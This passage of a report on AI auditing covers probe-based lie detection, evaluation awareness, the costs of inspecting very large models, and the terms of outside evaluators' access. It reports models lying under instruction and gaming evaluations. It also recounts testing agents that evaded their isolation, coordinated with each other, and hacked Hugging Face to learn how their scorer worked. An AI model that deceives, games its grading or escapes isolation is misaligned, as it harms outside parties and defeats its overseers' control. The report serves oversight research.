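Goyal, Cen and Ho published a more controlled comparison in November 2026. They varied three of an auditor's resources together: how much of the model it can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing power it has, measured by the size of its probe. The probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. Access started with the model's output alone, then added its logits or token probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, from the output inward.

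| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models, 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
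| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Queries and computing power | Access | Access, mainly one hidden layer |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

where f(x) is the prediction for person x and A marks the group. If a classifier approves 60 percent of one group's loan applications and 45 percent of the other's, the gap is 0.15. With reasonably large probes, extra queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is what one would expect, because the gap is defined by the outputs and an auditor who sees enough of them can calculate it.

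In the manipulation task, the simulated developer took the auditor's query but returned the model's response to a similar input that gave the opposite prediction. With the prediction alone, probes did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the input the model actually received that later layers discard, so it can reveal a mismatch with the query. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

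The lie detection task used recorded answers from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the system prompt.

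Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the auditors' AUROC by an average of 0.13. Each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. Auditors reached an AUROC of 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Using a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with the full set of transcripts.

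The benefit of access also depended on the model. Probes using only the reply text reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where probes kept improving with deeper layers, and the only one where extra data could make up for having no access. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore suit Mistral poorly.

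The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the training data and access, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on others. In one of the new kinds, the model pretended not to know something when a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, similar pressure led the model to choose a different answer than it gave in neutral conditions, and the Llama and Mistral probes did roughly no better than chance. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse. Access to hidden layers also made performance worse on the lies about choices, where probes did best with token probabilities.

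Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to detect traces of an instruction to deceive. This fits the results for Llama, whose probe did best on the one new kind of lie in which the system prompt could also tell the model to lie. A model that lies without being instructed to would leave no such trace.

### The dispute over black-box testing

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks on a model's safeguards, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

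Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators also need this access because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It wants them to have the model's raw reasoning, its activations and, where the developer uses steering to suppress awareness, the ability to do the same. It says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That assumption is a sensible precaution when testing for deception, but the evidence does not show that it is always true. Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview had limited effects on several of the behaviors Anthropic measured. Apollo Research also tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

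The finding of diminishing returns is mostly compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues. In the lie detection task, returns diminished after the first hidden layer, but reading even that layer requires more than black-box access. In the manipulation task, output alone was useless. Only the fairness results favor black-box testing, and two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers. Goyal and colleagues gave their auditors activations to read but did not let them steer the model, use gradients or fine-tune, so the study did not test those methods. They describe their results as a lower bound, since a better-designed probe might get more out of the same access.

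The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. Black-box access with enough queries may be sufficient for claims about outputs under known conditions, such as a model's accuracy or its fairness gap. Outputs alone leave too many explanations open when the claim is that a model is honest, or that it would behave the same way outside a test. Inspecting the model's internals can rule out some of those explanations, but only to the extent that the inspection method has been shown to work on similar cases, which it often hasn't for new kinds of lie.

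People also disagree about which outsiders should have such access to closed models. The expense of inspecting the largest models is another obstacle.

### Repeating an inspection

A probe reading comes from a second trained model, so another team needs a record of that model as well. The record should include the examples used to train the probe, the layer and token position it reads, and its threshold. In the earlier example, the new prompt scored 3.6 before the offset, above the threshold of 2.3. A team that raised the threshold to 4 to reduce false alarms would no longer class the prompt as a test. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so two teams can report the same AUROC and still flag very different numbers of conversations.

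Ordinary numerical differences can change the result when a value is near the threshold. In Cankaya's tests, a major software update caused changes of up to 5 percent. A 5 percent change would move the example's 3.6 by 0.18.

A probe can look better than it is when researchers select it using the same data they use to report its score. Goyal and colleagues trained 64 probes for each combination of resources, and their trade-off charts show whichever scored best on the test data. An auditor who trains one probe will probably get a somewhat lower score. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the probe and layer on one set of data and reporting the score on another.

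Inspection results may not carry over from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic found that the effects of steering individual features often changed during the later stages of training. Its steering experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the effect on the released version could be larger or smaller. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that an Olmo model had a direction separating tests from ordinary use before it learned to follow instructions, and that this direction stayed almost identical through the later stages of training.

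A replication should go beyond rerunning the saved probe. A second team could write its own prompts, train a new probe, and test it on kinds of deception that neither team used in training. It could also try an unrelated method, as Anthropic did when it compared its probe with the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished verbalizers for popular open models, so anyone with enough hardware can test the method on those models. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can check the readings from Mythos Preview.

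## Inspecting very large models

Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers probed for evaluation awareness, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on two large GPUs. The largest open models have 14 to 40 times as many weights. Outside groups have inspected some of these, but the work requires expensive hardware and special software, so many groups use a shortcut such as a compressed copy or a smaller model.

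### The arithmetic of a trillion weights

A model with N weights stored at b bits each occupies N × b/8 bytes, so a trillion weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes of memory for its H200 GPU. The 16-bit copy therefore needs at least 15 H200s and the 4-bit copy needs four, with little room left for the text being processed. In practice, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a set of instructions for running a trillion-weight model at 4 bits, calls for eight.

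Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, needs far more memory. With Adam, the standard optimizer, each weight typically takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages based on past gradients. That comes to 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which requires at least 114 H200s.

Inspection also requires storage for the data it produces. For each token, a model passes a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to it. If the vector has d numbers and the model has L layers, saving it once per layer at 16 bits per number takes 2 × L × d bytes per token. With d = 7,168 and L = 61, that is about 0.87 megabytes per token, or 0.87 terabytes per million tokens.

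*Kimi K2 Base*, the card Moonshot AI published with the weights, gives those as the real dimensions of Kimi K2. The table compares it with Kimi K3, a larger model the company released in July 2026. The K3 figures come from the configuration in *Kimi K3*.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers and width | 61 × 7,168 | 93 × 7,168 |
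| Experts used per token, in each layer that has them | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared |
| Size at 16 bits | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Size as released | About 1 TB (8-bit) | 1.56 TB (mostly 4-bit) |
| Memory for full fine-tuning | 16 TB | 45 TB |
| One vector per layer, per million tokens | 0.87 TB | 1.33 TB |

At exactly 4 bits per weight, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the scaling factor stored with every group of 32 weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* also points out that the attention layers, shared experts and some other parts are not quantized.

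vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* puts the rent for the NVIDIA server at $71.92 an hour, plus about $100 a month for storage. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, although vLLM's instructions don't list that chip. At Runpod's rate, two servers for the 15 hours that the Kimi verifier took would cost about $2,200. A funded laboratory can afford that, but a student who expects to repeat an experiment many times probably can't.

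An evaluator who wants to fine-tune K3 to look for hidden abilities does not need 45 terabytes. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168, an adapter of rank 16 has 229,376 trainable weights, about 0.4 percent of the original 51 million. LMSYS (2026) trained adapters on the 4-bit K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. Adapters can bring out a lot of performance, but if one fails to bring out an ability, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

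### What mixtures of experts change

Both Kimi models are mixtures of experts. K2 uses only about 3 percent of its weights for any one token, so it takes little compute to run for its size. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

An evaluator with one GPU can keep most of the experts in main memory. The experts of Alibaba's 235-billion-weight Qwen3 take up 454 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an 80-gigabyte GPU holds less than a fifth of them. Keeping the rest in main memory slows the model down and, with most existing software, makes its routing less stable. When Gu and colleagues introduced differences the size of rounding errors into the off-GPU experts of a smaller Qwen3 model, 15.8 percent of routing decisions picked a different expert. A more precise router only reduced this to 13.5 percent. Someone studying a particular expert may therefore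 find it active on a token in one run and idle in the next.

Probes on the residual stream work as they do in any other model, because every token has a residual stream. A probe on an expert's neurons gets data only from the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If K2's router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 2 percent of them, so a set of 5,000 labeled examples would shrink to about 104 per expert.

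Researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to understand than ordinary models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models, using between one and 64 neurons at a time. A single neuron often identified a concept nearly as well as a larger group did in mixture-of-experts models, but single neurons did much worse in ordinary models. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts, which ranged from a quarter in Mixtral to about 6 percent in a Qwen3 model. They conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and that researchers can label whole experts without training a sparse autoencoder for every layer.

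The comparison is probably somewhat biased toward mixtures of experts, because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to do well. K3 uses under 2 percent of its experts for each token, so applying the trend to it would also mean extrapolating well beyond the models they tested.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a less encouraging view in *RouterInterp*. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 topics. If an expert handled one subject, its features would all fall under one topic, but they fell under 11.3 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for features picked at random. The researchers' best descriptions of experts scored 0.49 out of 1 when a language model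 used them to predict which tokens an expert would receive, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens alone.

The two findings may both hold, since an expert could consist of clear, single-purpose neurons and still perform a dozen unrelated tasks. Labeling it with one task would then miss most of what it does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives preliminary support for this reading. It traced how two Qwen models handled 23 short prompts and found signs that one expert may represent different features with different small groups of neurons. The tracing also removed every routed expert from layers 25 to 29, and the researchers could not tell whether those experts had little influence or the method had failed.

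### Getting activations out of a fast engine

Programs such as vLLM and SGLang make large models affordable to run, but they were built to return text. Cankaya found that vLLM's public interface offers only token probabilities. A tester can attach hooks, code that copies out values during the computation, but these tend to break when the vLLM version changes. They also don't work with CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that vLLM replays for speed.

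The company Goodfire ran into these problems with Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, cuts long prompts into pieces and divides each layer among eight GPUs. Code that saves whatever passes through may record a fragment of a vector, eight copies of it, or a vector from another request. Goodfire modified SGLang to copy the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their results, and to label each vector with its source.

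Goodfire could then collect activations for 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU server. At that rate, ten servers would take about six hours to process 3 billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would take close to a week on the same hardware. The activations from one layer took up 33 terabytes after compression, and those from all 61 layers would have taken up about 2,600 terabytes before compression. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

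Other evaluators no longer have to build all this themselves. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on in the British government's public code repository, reads and steers the residual stream of models spread over several servers. In one test, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations. This took 4 minutes 26 seconds for Kimi K2.5 (a trillion weights) on 16 H100s, and 1 minute 58 seconds for Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) on two. Kimi used about 18 times as much GPU time, though it has 37 times as many weights. The add-on handles only the residual stream, so reading attention or individual experts requires extending it or using a slower, more flexible tool.

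Copying a model's activations can also change its output slightly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that copies activations while adding 0.4 to 6.8 percent to the running time of batch jobs. In a small Qwen3 model, copying from most points left the 16-bit output identical bit for bit. Copying two intermediate results in attention changed the output, because the software could no longer merge neighboring steps and had to round between them. The library could not copy the attention scores, because fast attention routines never write them out in full. To repeat an inspected run exactly, a team should therefore attach the same hooks in the same places.

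### Shared research services

Researchers without a suitable server can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by Northeastern University with a supercomputing center in Illinois. They write inspection code with NNsight, an open-source library, and can try it on a small model on their own machine before running the same code on NDIF's copy of a large one. NDIF runs the requested operations on every GPU that holds part of the model and sends back the results. Many people can share one loaded model because an experiment may need it for less than a second.

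The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it is open only to research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator. People without either can use NNsight on their own hardware.

NDIF's capacity is also limited. As of June 2026, its *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one server with eight H200s and six servers with four older A40s each. The largest models on offer were Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Both were labelled "warm" where smaller models were labelled "hot", which presumably means that NDIF loads them on request. The H200 server has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for either model but not for both at once, if Llama runs at 16 bits and DeepSeek at its native 8. Kimi K2 would barely fit, and K3 would not. Academic users of the service were therefore working with models much smaller than the largest open ones.

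### Whether a quantized copy will do

Quantizing a 16-bit model to 4 bits saves three quarters of the memory. For most models, an evaluator then needs to know whether findings about the quantized copy also hold for the original. K3 is an exception because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights and released it that way.

Directions in the activations seem to survive quantization well. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) fitted a steering method on the full-precision model to reduce toxic text, then applied it to quantized copies. Quantization shifted average activations by 7 to 11 percent at 4 bits and 2 to 3 percent at 8 bits, but the method still removed 88 to 92 percent of the toxicity. Fitting it again on the 4-bit copy worked no better. The experiment could not rule out that quantization made the method slightly less effective.

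Quantization can change a model's behavior even when probes still work well. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) cites two earlier studies. Duan made 840 comparisons and found that quantization typically lowered a probe's AUROC by well under 0.01. Kadadekar found that quantizing to 4 bits cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up, and that probes were poor at detecting the damage. An evaluator could therefore find the same "harmful request" direction in the original and quantized models even though the quantized one refuses far less often. Comparing how often the two models refuse would reveal the difference, and requires only black-box access to the original.

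Researchers often compare versions by the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. But an evaluator estimates each direction from a limited number of examples, so two estimates differ even within one model. The size of this error depends on

κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of examples, ρ measures how far apart the two groups of activations are, and d is the number of activations. With few examples and a wide model, κ is small and even identical directions look different. The remedy is to split the examples in half and compute the direction twice within the quantized model. If the halves have a similarity of 0.8, then a similarity of 0.8 with the original is no sign that quantization moved anything. Psychologists make the same kind of correction when they compare scores from unreliable tests.

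Sparse autoencoder features may be more fragile. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that quantization can damage these features without the damage showing up in perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The study covered two model families and a simple simulated form of quantization, and it did not test whether the damage affects steering or audits.

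### Smaller models, fewer layers and cheaper methods

Using a smaller model from the same family reduces the hardware needed the most. A model with four billion weights takes 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and runs on a good desktop computer. It is suitable for developing a method, but findings about it may not apply to the larger model. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 and gaming of evaluations in GLM-5, a Chinese model with about 750 billion weights. They did not find the same behavior in smaller models. Failing to find a behavior in a small model is therefore very weak evidence that the larger one lacks it, at least for behavior that depends on recognizing a test.

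Sampling layers or tokens is safer, because every reading still comes from the original model. Saving one layer of K2 instead of 61 cuts storage from 0.87 megabytes per token to about 14 kilobytes. In the lie detection task that Goyal and colleagues studied, using one hidden layer gave most of the benefit of using all of them. But a sample can miss something. If a feature is active on one token in 10 million, a sample of a million tokens has about a 10 percent chance of including it at all, whereas Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would include it about 300 times.

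An evaluator with a trained probe can avoid most of the storage. A linear probe on K2's residual stream has 7,168 weights and an offset, and the software can compute the probe's score during the run and save only that number. The score does not show how the model uses the information.

Circuit tracing is meant to supply that explanation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the steps for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers first trained transcoders, small networks that imitate part of each layer using features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they then computed how strongly every active feature affected later features and the output, removed the weak connections, and had human experts work out the circuit from what was left. The calculation freezes some of the model's operations at their values for that prompt, so the circuit may not hold for other prompts. Circuit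 tracing gives more detail than probes but covers only a handful of tokens, while probes can give usable readings over millions.

### Cost, methods and human understanding

Size alone doesn't prevent inspection. Anthropic read and steered the activations of Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and Goodfire did the same with another developer's trillion-weight model. The remaining difficulties have separate causes, and more money would resolve only some of them.

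Rent and memory mainly limit outsiders, and a grant or a larger shared service would remove that limit for most open models. Some methods also scale poorly, which affects developers too. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful autoencoder for a small model, but that K2 Thinking needed billions. If a model uses ten times as many weights per token and needs a hundred times as many tokens, collecting the activations takes about a thousand times as much computation. Larger models also need larger autoencoders. An autoencoder with 16 features for each dimension of K2's residual stream would have about 1.6 billion weights for a single layer, and autoencoders for all 61 layers would have about 100 billion in total. Even a wealthy developer may not train large enough autoencoders. Anthropic suspected that the ones it trained for Mythos Preview were too small.

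More computing power also doesn't help people absorb the results. K3 has 82,432 routed experts, and a person who spent one minute reading a description of each would need about 34 working weeks. If the descriptions were no better than those for gpt-oss-20b, many would be wrong or incomplete. AI agents can read much more, and the ones that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues equipped with a verbalizer found hidden problems. But an evaluator who relies on such agents has to check their conclusions some other way, for example by steering the model and seeing whether its behavior changes as the agents predict.

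## Who gets access to closed models, and on what terms

Kimi K3 is expensive to inspect, but anyone who can pay for the hardware may do so. The developer of a closed model decides which outsiders get more access than the public service offers, for how long, and what they may publish. Until recently, most outside evaluators got a few days with a nearly finished model. This began to change in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work on their premises, though on different terms.

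### What outside evaluators usually receive

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels (AL), each adding to the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
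| Model | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, a variant without safety training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning toward any objective |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, dangerous topics in the training data, design of the safety filters | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
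| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The variant without safety training, often called "helpful-only", rarely refuses a request. Evaluators can use this variant to find out whether the model could answer a dangerous question that the safety-trained version declines.

Many evaluators do not get even AL1 access. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. More time also gives the developer more opportunity to change the model, so the version released after a 20-day evaluation may differ from the one tested.

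Leading developers now commonly give outside evaluators black-box access before release, and some evaluators also see the model's written reasoning. Access to early versions is less common, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Access to fine-tuning and token probabilities is rarer, and most of Charnock and colleagues' examples date from 2022 and 2023. They found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. Their survey used public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further.

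A short test can also miss changes made before a model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The independent finding therefore applied only to the earlier safeguards, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the released ones.

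Some evaluators get much more access to the company than to its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR says that Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for the review. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Access to a model through a public interface would not have allowed these tests, because they targeted the companies' own monitoring.

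Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. They describe the first level as the best practice as of January 2026 and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at the third or fourth level, so every current audit relies to some extent on the company's honesty. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of the audits it recommends.

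### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and agreed to answer seven questions:

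- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal it?
- How did they collaborate?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded anything after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that the agents went on to compromise more of its own systems. OpenAI covered the wider story in its own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

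The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They therefore couldn't rerun the agents with one thing changed, and had only records of what the agents had done.

The records were unusually rich, however. They included about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and the researchers also spoke with nine OpenAI staff. No single level describes the investigation well, because it fell below AL1 in time and in access to the main model but came closer to AL3 in information.

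The researchers' findings became considerably stronger after they returned for more data. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked in their data for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Before that check, they had little way of knowing how much was missing. They could not repeat all their earlier experiments on the last visit, so some results are still based on the smaller set.

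The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had used the message board. The researchers say these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that other errors probably remain. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

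OpenAI could redact any private information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They say the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

METR also discloses that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces the same pressure. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for a law requiring this if companies refuse.

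### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The breach strengthened the case for giving evaluators access much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose during development. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators work within the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

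In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like" access. The team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

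METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to redact any private information. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster.

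METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

Outsiders still can't recalculate the estimate or test whether another method would give a different one. Public benchmark scores may show that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but not how much of the speedup is due to AI doing research. A second evaluator with the same access could attempt a replication, but only if Anthropic agreed.

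Readers also have to trust METR's judgment, not just its honesty, because the hidden evidence wasn't a single clear measurement. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. One reason to trust METR's judgment is that it has published unwelcome findings about its host before, including the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring system.

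### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Together, the agreements cover model alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. All four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

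Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not do.

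Staff from Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for understanding AI systems, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will judge how well the tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task. Such a review is valuable because readers of OpenAI's reports see the scores from these tests but often can't examine the tests.

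| Evaluator and host | Scope | Right to publish | Host's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, using internal tools | Yes, with no veto | Can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion of controls, from training to internal use | Yes, including the limits of its access | Can redact confidential information and ask for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | Yes | The same |
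| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed work within the program on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Yes | The same |

The agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" to internal systems that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms may well deter employees with concerns from approaching Apollo.

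OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and considers the evaluators credible, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The program is still a large improvement on the week that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research can study models during training and internal use, when OpenAI may still be able to correct a problem easily.

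### What the law requires

None of these arrangements came from a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given government institutes early access to models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they still have to negotiate the terms.

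The European Union has gone furthest in regulating access to closed models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The European Commission can request access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, but the Act gives other researchers no general right of access. A Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

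The Code does not define "appropriate" access. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. A developer could therefore sign the Code and still argue that token probabilities, let alone activations, go beyond what it promised. Charnock and colleagues also read the Code as treating 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code calls for outsiders who monitor a model after release to have the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. It also calls for evaluation teams to get training data and past test results where a particular risk makes them relevant.

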